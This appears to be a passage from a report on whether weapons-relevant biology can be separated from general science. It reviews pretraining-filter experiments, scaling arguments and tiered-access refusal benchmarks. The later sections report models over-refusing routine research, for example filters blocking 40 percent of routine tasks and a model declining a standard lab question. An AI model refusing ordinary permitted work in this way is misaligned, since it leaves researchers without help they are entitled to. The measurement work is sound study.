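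When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model filtered to remove medical knowledge answered that a cold involves "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C. It had evidently never learned that a cold is an illness, and it would be useless to a patient. People want models to have medical knowledge, unlike knowledge of weapons, and the researchers removed it only for the experiment.

The researchers classed virology, immunology and medical genetics as medical subjects, largely because the exams cover them, and public health and epidemiology as non-medical. The subjects closest to biological weapons were therefore again among those the filter was meant to remove. The experiment shows that a model can lose virology and keep most of biology, but it does not test whether a model can lose only part of virology.

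Other results show that filtering depends heavily on placing the boundary well. When Rathi and Radford added random labelling errors, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much weaker. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but in their tests aggressive filtering lowered performance across the board. Delaying the filter until 40 percent of the way through training also made it around ten times less effective. A developer therefore has to set the boundary before training starts, when, according to the no-line claim, nobody can reliably state one.

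When the researchers taught their models to decline health questions, the model trained with document filtering also declined ordinary requests almost as often, while the models trained with token filtering did not. Both O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford found filtering harder to undo than methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

Rathi and Radford summarise the strength of a filter as a "compute slowdown". The calculation starts from a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as developers spend more computing power on training, and for unfiltered models it roughly follows a power law:

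*L* = *k* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the loss on medical text, *C* is the compute used in training, and *k* and α are constants estimated from the data. The researchers train a filtered model with compute *C*<sub>f</sub> and measure its loss on medical text. They then use the curve for unfiltered models to find the compute, *C*<sub>b</sub>, that would have given the same loss. The slowdown is

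*C*<sub>f</sub> / *C*<sub>b</sub>

Among the largest models, the one trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one-thirtieth of the compute. When a placeholder replaced the medical tokens instead, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The number is so large partly because loss changes slowly with compute. If α were 0.05, for example, a slowdown of 30 would mean that filtering raised loss on medical text by about 19 percent, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean that it raised loss by about 56 percent. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the increase in loss is only about three times as large.

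The exact figure of 7,000 also looks less certain than the direction of the result. If training text grew in proportion to model size, as in the standard recipe, the largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute is much less than the smallest model used, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the unfiltered models the researchers trained. The figure of 30 for document filtering is well within the range those models cover.

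Loss is also what filtering acts on most directly, since one version of the method keeps the model from training on medical tokens. The researchers recognised this, which is partly why they also gave the models exams and asked for written answers. Those tests are better evidence that the knowledge was missing. The slowdown grew with model size in this series, but that trend doesn't establish whether the slowdown would last in models hundreds of times larger.

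### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They scored each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on the same amount of unfiltered text.

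The filtered model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would score 25 percent, Chen's team reports this as a relative reduction of 33 percent:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The fall is well outside the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, but the model kept two-thirds of its lead over chance. At the same threshold, it showed no significant loss in chemistry and biology, mathematics, code, prose or general knowledge. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

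Chen and colleagues conclude that they can "effectively separate harmful from harmless data". That overstates the result, because their filter left most of the measured knowledge in place. Elsewhere in the same post, they more cautiously note that general scientific knowledge can help malicious and legitimate users alike, and they call it an open question how far anyone can target the harmful part.

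They also tried six kinds of classifier, and one comparison bears on the no-line claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written description of harmful content, was the most accurate classifier on their test documents. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller, specially trained classifier had flagged. This combination failed, and the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

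The researchers suggest two reasons. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by AI models, which may differ from real ones. They also think harm may be too subtle to specify easily in a written instruction, so a classifier can learn it better from labelled examples. If the second reason is right, the Fink committee was partly right that nobody could state the contrast "in categorical terms". But the smaller classifier learned a useful boundary from examples. People may be able to draw a usable line without being able to put it into words, though others would find it hard to check.

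| Experiment | What the filter removed | Effect on that subject | Effect on nearby subjects | Effect on distant subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to the WMDP topics | At chance in the cloze format; about half the lead over chance lost in multiple choice | Minor in school and college biology; virology and medical genetics left out | 0.1 to 1.7 points lost on MMLU |
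| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, including virology and immunology | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | None visible |
| Chen and colleagues | Text on four kinds of weapon | A third of the lead over chance lost | No significant loss at the chosen threshold; losses in chemistry and biology when stricter | No significant loss |

The effect was in the same direction in all three experiments, but its size is hard to compare because no team repeated another's set-up. Rathi and Radford, whose paper first appeared about six months after the other two, used a different subject and much smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues, so their paper supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the biosecurity result.

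### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data by August 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of those statements gave precise details of what the company had removed, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. In early 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers used basic filtering as part of their safety work.

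Chen and colleagues gave more detail than this about Anthropic's research, describing the classifiers and reporting the losses and gains. But they gave the model's size only as "medium" and did not say what share of the data they had removed, or whether any released version of Claude was trained on data filtered this way.

Companies have reason to keep their lists of removed documents secret, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered-out documents as a precaution. But they published their models and described the filter in detail, so other people can measure what the models lost. A company could similarly publish its filtered model's scores in virology and immunology without revealing any documents.

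### What a multiple-choice score measures

A lower WMDP score does not necessarily mean a lower chance of someone making a weapon, partly because the score is an imperfect measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent of the biology questions right. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The researchers removed those 405, but clever guessing may still account for some of the above-chance score on the rest.

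A failed experiment by the same researchers supports this suspicion. They rewrote papers on the forget topics to contain false information, expecting models trained on them to know even less. Instead, the models' proxy-knowledge scores often went up. If the rewriting worked as intended, the papers could not have taught the correct answers, so the researchers think the models had become familiar enough with the style of the subject to guess better. This makes the cloze results, in which filtered models fell to chance, somewhat more trustworthy than the multiple-choice ones.

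Even a perfect test of facts would leave out most of what a weapons programme needs. WMDP tests whether models can recognise correct statements, not whether they can plan an experiment, interpret a photograph of a failed one or use other software. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the information but lacked the skill. A filter mainly limits information, and only the information people get from one model. Someone who can find a paper containing that information in a library, or give it to the model directly, has lost much less than the model's score suggests.

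WMDP can also overstate the success of filtering, because much of the practical help a model could give a dangerous user may remain. A model that lacks particular facts about viruses may still help that user plan, buy equipment or work out why an experiment failed, since those abilities come from general training that the filter leaves alone.

Those who argue that filtering out hazardous knowledge also harms legitimate biology can fairly object that the tests of harmless knowledge are equally crude. A college biology exam would not reveal that a model had become worse at helping an immunologist design a study. O'Brien and colleagues admit that removing so much text may affect a model in ways standard tests miss. "No significant loss" on MMLU is good evidence that a model can still pass exams, but much weaker evidence that it is as useful to a working biologist as before.

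### Near the boundary and far from it

Filtering removed hazardous knowledge without making models noticeably worse in subjects far from the hazard, such as physics, history and general biology, even though the filters sometimes removed a large amount of text. For models of the sizes tested, this rules out the broadest form of the inseparability claim, that a filter cannot remove hazardous knowledge without badly damaging the rest of a model's scientific knowledge.

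Filtering near the boundary causes some loss of scientific knowledge, and the loss appears to grow as the filter cuts closer to ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology when they removed medicine, and Chen and colleagues saw losses in chemistry and biology when they set their filter too strictly. *Deep Ignorance* excluded virology from its test because the researchers judged the overlap too great for the scores to be useful, which is also a kind of evidence.

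These results don't refute the claim that filtering out the hazard also removes some biology, because the filtered papers are themselves scientific research. A virologist who asks a filtered model about them will get worse answers, even if people in other fields notice no difference. The results do suggest that the loss falls mainly on a small group of specialists rather than on science as a whole, which matters a great deal when weighing that loss against the benefit of filtering.

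To test the disputed cases, researchers would have to separate the most hazardous virology from the rest. Experts could label virology papers by how much each would help an attacker. Developers could then filter out only the worst and test the model on research-level questions about vaccine design and surveillance. If its scores held up while the hazardous knowledge disappeared, that would be strong evidence against the claim that removing the hazard also removes the biology. If both declined together, the claim's defenders would have their best evidence yet. Anyone can already run an easier first test, because O'Brien and colleagues released their models, which can be given the virology questions the team left out. The results would show how much virology a broad filter removes, but not how much a more careful filter could preserve.

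## Whether a more capable model moves the line toward general science

The largest model in those filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. Companies now release far larger models and train them to reason through problems step by step. A filter that keeps knowledge out of a small model might fail on a large one, because a model that reasons well enough could work out what the filter removed.

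The older debate over the derivation claim was about whether people who knew the general science could work out the dangerous part. Models, unlike people, become much better at reasoning from one year to the next, so the claim could be true of later models even if it is false of today's.

### From one removed fact to the textbook

The argument that capability moves the line has four steps:

1. A developer removes a hazardous fact from the training text.
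2. A capable enough model can rebuild the fact from other things it has learned, which are the fact's premises.
3. To keep the fact out of the model, the developer must therefore remove premises too. They are more general than the fact, and more scientists use them.
4. A still more capable model can rebuild the missing premises from even more general ones, so the developer has to remove those as well.

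If the argument is sound, a filter has to remove more legitimate science each time models improve, until it reaches introductory textbooks. Once models reason well enough to derive weapons knowledge from general science, no line between the two would hold for long, and any restriction on weapons knowledge would also restrict legitimate science.

Specialists treat the question as open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, calls it unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need ever more extensive filtering of their training data. It also lists as an open question whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text that passes the filter.

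The second step assumes that text is enough without experiments, which is doubtful for much of biology. Even the Fink committee found the deaths of vaccinated mice in the mousepox experiment somewhat surprising. A model given the same literature might have listed those deaths as one possibility among many, and only the experiment could show which was real.

Errors also build up over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose rebuilding a fact takes ten inferences, and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It will reach the right answer about 35 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance on each inference, a model will reach the right answer about 90 percent of the time, so greater capability would matter a great deal. But the user still couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one without testing it, and a weapons programme that follows a wrong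 answer may lose months.

The argument also assumes that deriving a fact is easier than looking it up. If the fact is in a published paper, a person with library access will usually find it faster than a model can derive it. Derivation matters most for facts that are hard to find, either because scientists withheld them or because nobody has discovered them yet. A filter cannot remove an undiscovered fact from the training text, so it could only remove the premises a model would use to derive it.

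The third step is weaker than it looks. A chain of reasoning fails if any one of its premises is missing, so a developer who wants to block it can remove the premise that the fewest scientists use. This stops working if many separate chains lead to the same fact. The premises also don't have to be more general than the fact. A model may most easily guess something about one virus from similar facts about its close relatives, in which case the filter would expand to cover research on those relatives rather than textbook biology.

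### Viral proteins removed from models of five sizes

In biology, the best evidence on how filtering changes with scale comes from protein language models. These learn from sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, instead of from written text. During training, the model learns to predict amino acids that have been hidden from it. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, which mutations will stop a protein from working.

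In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. They trained other models of the same sizes on the same data without the viral proteins, which made up less than 1 percent of it. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

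The researchers then had each model rank mutations by likely effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements from 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral ones. They scored the match by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Proteins | Gain from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model | Gain for filtered models | Share of the gain that filtered models achieved |
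|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (95% interval 13 to 60) |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (95% interval 96 to 103) |

The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones as they grew. The two smallest filtered models ranked viral mutations about as well as unfiltered ones, but the largest scored 0.124 lower. This suggests that larger models were not rebuilding the missing knowledge from the proteins that remained. Filtering barely changed performance on non-viral proteins at any size, so in this experiment greater scale did not increase the filter's harm to the rest of biology.

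The experiment also tested something close to the third step of the argument. A broader filter removed the viral proteins and about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble them. If larger models learn more about viruses from these similar proteins, removing them should hurt larger models more. The table below gives the increase, in nats, in each model's error when it predicts hidden amino acids in viral proteins. The last column is calculated from the other two.

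| Model size (parameters) | Added error when viral proteins go | Further error when their relatives go too | Relatives' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 8% |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 4% |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | 33% |

The relatives made no reliable difference to the two smallest models, but they account for a third of the damage to the largest. The moving-line argument predicts this, because a bigger model learns more from neighbouring material, so a developer who wants the same effect has to filter more widely. Some of these relatives may actually be viral, though, since animal genomes contain many old genes that came from retroviruses. Removing those would correct a labelling problem, not really extend the filter into general science.

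Even the broader filter left the average error on non-viral proteins within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's. But a loss on the relatives could barely change that average. They make up about 4 percent of the non-viral proteins, so if their error rose by 0.1 nats, the average would rise by only 0.004. A biologist who works on those proteins might still notice the loss, as a virologist might with the language models in the previous section.

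Maiwald and colleagues also tried narrower filters that removed only some families of virus. In their models with 650 million parameters, performance fell mostly on the families the filter had removed. The models evidently could not make up for the missing examples with what they had learned from other viruses. This supports proposals to restrict data on a few dangerous viruses, since researchers working on other viruses would lose little.

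The results are less uniform than one would expect from the 36 percent figure, as most of the damage fell on one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. In the largest model, this family accounted for about 77.5 percent of the added error, and it was the only one for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had become worse. Among the 650-million-parameter models, the filter added 0.361 nats of error on most proteins from human viruses, but only 0.070 on those from officially listed dangerous pathogens and 0.008 on influenza A. The filter therefore had the least effect on some of the viruses that matter most to biosecurity. It tended to do more damage on families that the unfiltered model predicted well, so the effect may have been smaller on others partly because the model was already weaker there.

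The team could afford only one training run for each model, and it stopped training much earlier than the developers of the original model had. Further training on the removed sequences also restored most of what the filtered models had lost. More important for the argument that the line moves as models become more capable, a protein model doesn't reason in steps. It can detect statistical resemblances between proteins, but it can't read about an experiment and draw a conclusion from it.

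### How far behind, and for how long

Language models show the same widening gap. Rathi and Radford found it when they filtered medicine out of the training data, and according to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland and others reported it in July 2026 for models of up to 5 billion parameters. People often summarise this as filtering becoming more effective with scale, which is true when comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

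But someone worried about misuse may care more about whether a model is capable enough to help an attacker. The larger filtered models still scored higher than the smaller ones. In the protein study, they gained 0.071 on viral mutations even as they fell further behind the unfiltered models. A filtered model could therefore still reach that threshold, though later than an unfiltered one.

The compute slowdown gives a rough way to estimate how much later. Suppose that developers increase training compute by a factor of *g* each year, and that a filtered model needs *S* times as much compute as an unfiltered one to reach the same level. If *S* stays constant,

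delay in years = log *S* / log *g*

Rathi and Radford estimate a 30-fold slowdown from document filtering and a 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering. If compute grows fivefold a year, these amount to delays of about two years and about five and a half years, respectively.

The slowdown grew with scale in the experiments, which would make the delay longer. As compute increased, the filtered models' loss on medical text fell along a flatter curve than that of the unfiltered models. Suppose, for illustration, that the filtered curve is three-quarters as steep on a logarithmic scale. Each fivefold increase in compute would then improve a filtered model as much as an increase of 5<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 3.3 times, would improve an unfiltered one.

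| Slowdown when the unfiltered model reaches the danger level | Delay if the slowdown stays constant | Delay if the filtered curve is three-quarters as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 7,000 times | 5.5 years | 7.3 years |

As long as the filtered curve keeps falling towards the danger level, filtering only delays the model from reaching it. To hold a model's medical knowledge at a fixed level permanently, a developer would need the slowdown from filtering to grow as fast as compute, and the obvious way to try is to filter more and more widely. The finding that filters work better on larger models is therefore compatible with the moving-line argument.

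Better training methods would shorten these delays, because a developer could get the same result from less compute. The delays also describe how well a model predicts medical text, and nobody has shown how that relates to the help it would give someone working on a weapon. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from a handful of documents that slipped past the filter, or from a few examples found with a search tool. They call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters.

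### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

To rebuild a removed fact, a model has to combine clues from many documents, none of which contains the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do this. Their motivation was the censorship of dangerous knowledge, but they used harmless puzzles.

In one experiment, researchers took OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and trained it further on thousands of statements about distances. Each statement gave the distance between a place called only "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified City 50337, but together they implied that it was Paris. The model could then correctly answer questions about which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there without writing out any reasoning, although the new training text mentioned neither. It also did better than the baseline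 on similar puzzles about biased coins and unnamed mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them.

The stronger model's improvement supports the moving-line argument, but the puzzle was much easier than rebuilding a removed fact. The model had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to identify which city fitted the distances. A filtered model would lack the hazardous fact and have to construct it. The training set also contained about 5,000 clues for each hidden city and almost nothing else, whereas in a real collection of text a few relevant hints would be scattered among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable even in their puzzles, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex patterns.

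Later researchers found more examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky without being told so. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a stranger case, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds behaved in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) comes closer to scientific reasoning, because its models used facts from earlier training to explain patterns in later data.

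These experiments are good evidence that models learn things that aren't stated in their training text, so a developer can't assume a model lacks a piece of knowledge just because no training document contains it. But in each experiment, the model picked up a pattern in its examples or matched them to something it had already learned. None of the models had to discover a fact about the world that couldn't be inferred from its training data.

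In a test closer to the real problem, Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered protein model extra training on measured mutation effects, using only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap with the unfiltered model's score before any extra training. A developer who looked only at that percentage might conclude that harmless data had undone most of the filter's effect.

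However, the unfiltered model also improves with the same extra training. When both models received it, the gap between them narrowed by only about a fifth, from 0.116 to 0.091. It narrowed by a similar proportion on a separate set of viral experiments, from 0.154 to 0.123. General knowledge of how mutations affect proteins evidently carries over to viruses, but it replaced only a small part of what the filter had removed.

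If the concern is whether a model reaches a fixed level of danger, the 63 percent is still the more relevant figure, because an attacker has reason to care how well the model works but not whether a better one exists. A result that reassures someone that filtering made a difference can therefore still worry someone who wants the filtered model to stay below a threshold.

### Models trained only on old text

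A more direct test of the derivation claim would be to train a model only on data up to a certain date, then ask it for a discovery that people made later. This would be a filtered model whose forget domain is everything that happened after that date. It has to be trained from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work.

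One of the largest such models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing whether it can come up with later inventions and ideas, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theory of computing machines that Alan Turing published in 1936. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They have not reported results for any of these tests.

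The researchers also tested how well models trained on old text can learn to program a computer. They showed each model a few examples in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, these models did far worse than models trained on the modern web. The correct answers from the models trained on old text were all single-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, a model changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size. So far this is weak support for the derivation claim, but the improvement with size is what its defenders expect.

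*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on text from before 1900. After studying physics texts, the model was trained further to explain why nineteenth-century theory fails to account for observations such as radioactive decay. Its maker reports a score of 0.58 on a physics test and says that a later version did better. The score is hard to interpret without knowing what a good answer required. The model also relied on experiments, because its maker supplied the observations. Nineteenth-century physicists lacked some of those observations, and getting them was a large part of the work.

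Later text can also leak into the training data, since old books can carry modern introductions or the wrong date. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, despite the researchers' efforts to remove later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that a model's correct answer about an event after its cut-off may only mean that later text got into the training data. Likewise, someone who wanted to show that a model had derived a later result would first have to rule out that the result was in its training data.

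A clear success would be strong evidence for the derivation claim, but a failure would be much less informative for now, because these models are weak by current standards. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1931 to train a model that reasons as well as today's best.

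### What filtered models do with supplied documents

The filtering experiments have the same weakness. Their models were small, had no special training in long reasoning and mostly worked without tools, whereas the moving-line argument is about models that reason well. *DETER* (2026), another experiment in removing medical knowledge, tested models of up to about 1 billion parameters and states that its trends may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous abilities. A filtered model that fails to rebuild a fact may fail only because it is small, or because it could not reason at length or run a calculation before answering.

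Search tools call into question the other assumption, that rebuilding knowledge is easier than looking it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information on the removed subject when it was included in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that online search can likewise give a model knowledge that its developer kept out of training. A model with a search engine therefore has little need to derive a published fact from a textbook.

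A model's ability to look up documents weakens the argument's conclusion, that a developer must keep removing more general science, as much as it weakens filtering. If the model can read the dangerous paper itself, removing the textbook from its training data achieves very little, and a sensible developer would stop widening the filter and deal with the search tool instead. Removing the textbook makes sense only for a model without access to outside documents, or for facts that no available document contains.

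Reading a document also differs from having learned a field. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models can work with an unfamiliar structure that appears only in the prompt. Leading reasoning models did not completely solve the task, although many did markedly better than models anyone can download. A filtered model given a virology paper might similarly repeat its findings but apply them poorly to a new problem. The gap between repeating findings and applying them will probably shrink as models improve, which again supports the view that a filter's effect wears off.

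Rathi and Radford think that filtering would remain useful even then. A model that has to work out a subject from scratch must reason about it at length in writing, so software that monitors this reasoning for signs of danger would have much more to examine than if the model had recalled the answer. This helps only where the developer runs the model, because nobody is monitoring the reasoning when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

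### What developers have found in their largest models

Developers' risk thresholds are fixed levels of danger, like the one in the compute example. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks it considered intolerable. It tested 18 models, some with 685 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest filtered language model. None crossed a red line, but the lab could not rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said it would need more detailed threat modelling to reach a firmer conclusion. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

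Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and with novel ones. A model can help with a known weapon by recalling or finding what people have already written, while a novel weapon requires something that is not in any text. The company said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

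Taken at face value, this suggests that a leading model can add to the abilities of people who already have money and skill, but that its developer does not yet think it can supply the new science for a novel weapon. That is some evidence against the strongest form of the derivation claim. But it is a company's judgement of its own product, and it covers only one model, so it cannot show how much less a filtered version would have helped.

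A disputed case from September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a model derived a result or drew on material it was given. Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, however, a research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude had specialised laboratory results to work from, and the case is weak evidence of what a model could derive from general biology alone.

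## Whether to draw the line between users instead of between texts

Filtering a text out of training withholds it from everybody, including the vaccine researcher who needs it. With tiered access, the developer keeps the knowledge in the model but gives it only to people whose identity and work it has checked. This approach accepts most of the claim that scientific understanding and weapons capability overlap. Checking users makes sense if the same paper can help someone treat disease or carry out an attack, and nobody can tell from the text which use a reader intends.

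Tiered access still needs a line between texts, because someone has to decide which questions require a check, but mistakes do less harm. When a filter wrongly removes a paper, every virologist who uses the model loses the information in it, whereas an unnecessary identity check only takes some of a virologist's time, provided that she can pass it.

### Which questions need a check

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, proposed where to put the checks. The benchmark comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of expert review. The team divided the prompts into three sets.

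| Set | Prompts | Subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrowest and riskiest topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens | Only specially vetted researchers who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse, such as engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
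| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the first set's subject matter from training data, so their scheme combines filtering with tiered access. They believe only a "tiny fraction" of biological knowledge needs this treatment. The benchmark cannot test this expert judgement, because the team chose how many prompts to write for each set.

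They admit that the threshold of risk is "currently a gradient, not a solid line". To mark its safe side, they devoted 10 of the 24 themes in the Related Biology set to subjects close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety. They also expect to revise the sets as new risks emerge, so they accept, like US policymakers, that a boundary will not stay valid.

The team then ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from 10 developers and recorded whether the model gave a substantive answer. In the table, "restricted" prompts are the 398 in the first two sets, which a model should refuse when it has no information about who is asking.

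| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July 2026 | Permitted prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | Not repeated | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86 to 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95 to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1% | Not repeated | About 98% or more |
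| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98% or more |

The lowest refusal rate among the 52 models was 5.6 percent. GPT-oss 120B had the highest rate among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent of the permitted prompts.

These results partly support the shared-cost claim. Only Claude models refused more than 90 percent of the restricted prompts, and they also refused the most permitted ones. The questions that the two strictest models wrongly refused were mostly close to the boundary. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample. Within weeks, its refusal rate on restricted prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of permitted prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 points. Google apparently added a filter that distinguished restricted from permitted prompts fairly well, though Gemini still refused far fewer restricted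 prompts than the strictest models.

However, the permitted prompts may have been too easy to recognise. They tended to be shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so a filter could sort many of them by style. The scoring also gives a model credit for refusing all 149 prompts in the middle set, which Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask. If a company has no way to verify scientists, a high score partly measures how much legitimate research its model blocks.

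The line also moves after a model's release. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the permitted prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7 percent a week later, while its refusals of restricted prompts stayed near 99 percent. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refusals of restricted prompts fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent. Both changes came from filters around the models. A biologist whose question went unanswered in October might have got an answer in November without doing anything to earn more trust.

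### Ordinary biology on the wrong side

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran at the same time, tested models that carry out research tasks with tools and data files. It gave 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

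Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words such as "pathogen" more than to the biology. Their test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because they wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words and left those words in the routine ones. When asked to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more hazards, between 14.5 and 19.6 percent compared with 13 percent, but few of these runs got past the filters.

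Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, held the wording of tasks nearly constant. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins, and within each set only the target changed, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. Across 19 models, outright refusals ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on identical prompts. To measure whether a model refuses the right things, they used a standard statistic, Youden's *J*:

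*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing has a *J* of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

The two benchmarks differ on what counts as a correct refusal. Weidener and colleagues put a target in the riskiest tier if a protein database labels it a toxin. By that rule, designing a protein that binds to cobra venom would probably count as dual-use. Wintermute and colleagues include such a task among their routine ones because it resembles published work on antivenoms. Specialists trying to define the boundary therefore placed very similar requests on opposite sides of it. This is good evidence for the claim that there is no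 line, at least where the line depends on a keyword or a list. Both teams work mainly for companies that would presumably benefit from fewer refusals.

The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a case from a molecular biologist's daily work. He asked several models how a plant compound helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find the germ behind an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all the other models answered. The two reports he marked highest came from open-weight models, and one of them cost five cents. This was one question marked by one person, but here a misplaced line protected nobody, because the answer was available elsewhere, and it gave a clinical researcher a reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

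### Why rare hazards produce so many false alarms

Part of the trouble is the arithmetic that would make a screening rule for research flag mostly harmless projects, and it affects filters on questions and on training data too. With invented figures, suppose that a collection has a million documents, that 0.1 percent of them are hazardous, and that a filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones but wrongly removes 5 percent of the rest. It removes 950 hazardous documents and 49,950 harmless ones, about 53 harmless documents for each hazardous one. In general,

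harmless documents removed per hazardous one = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*)

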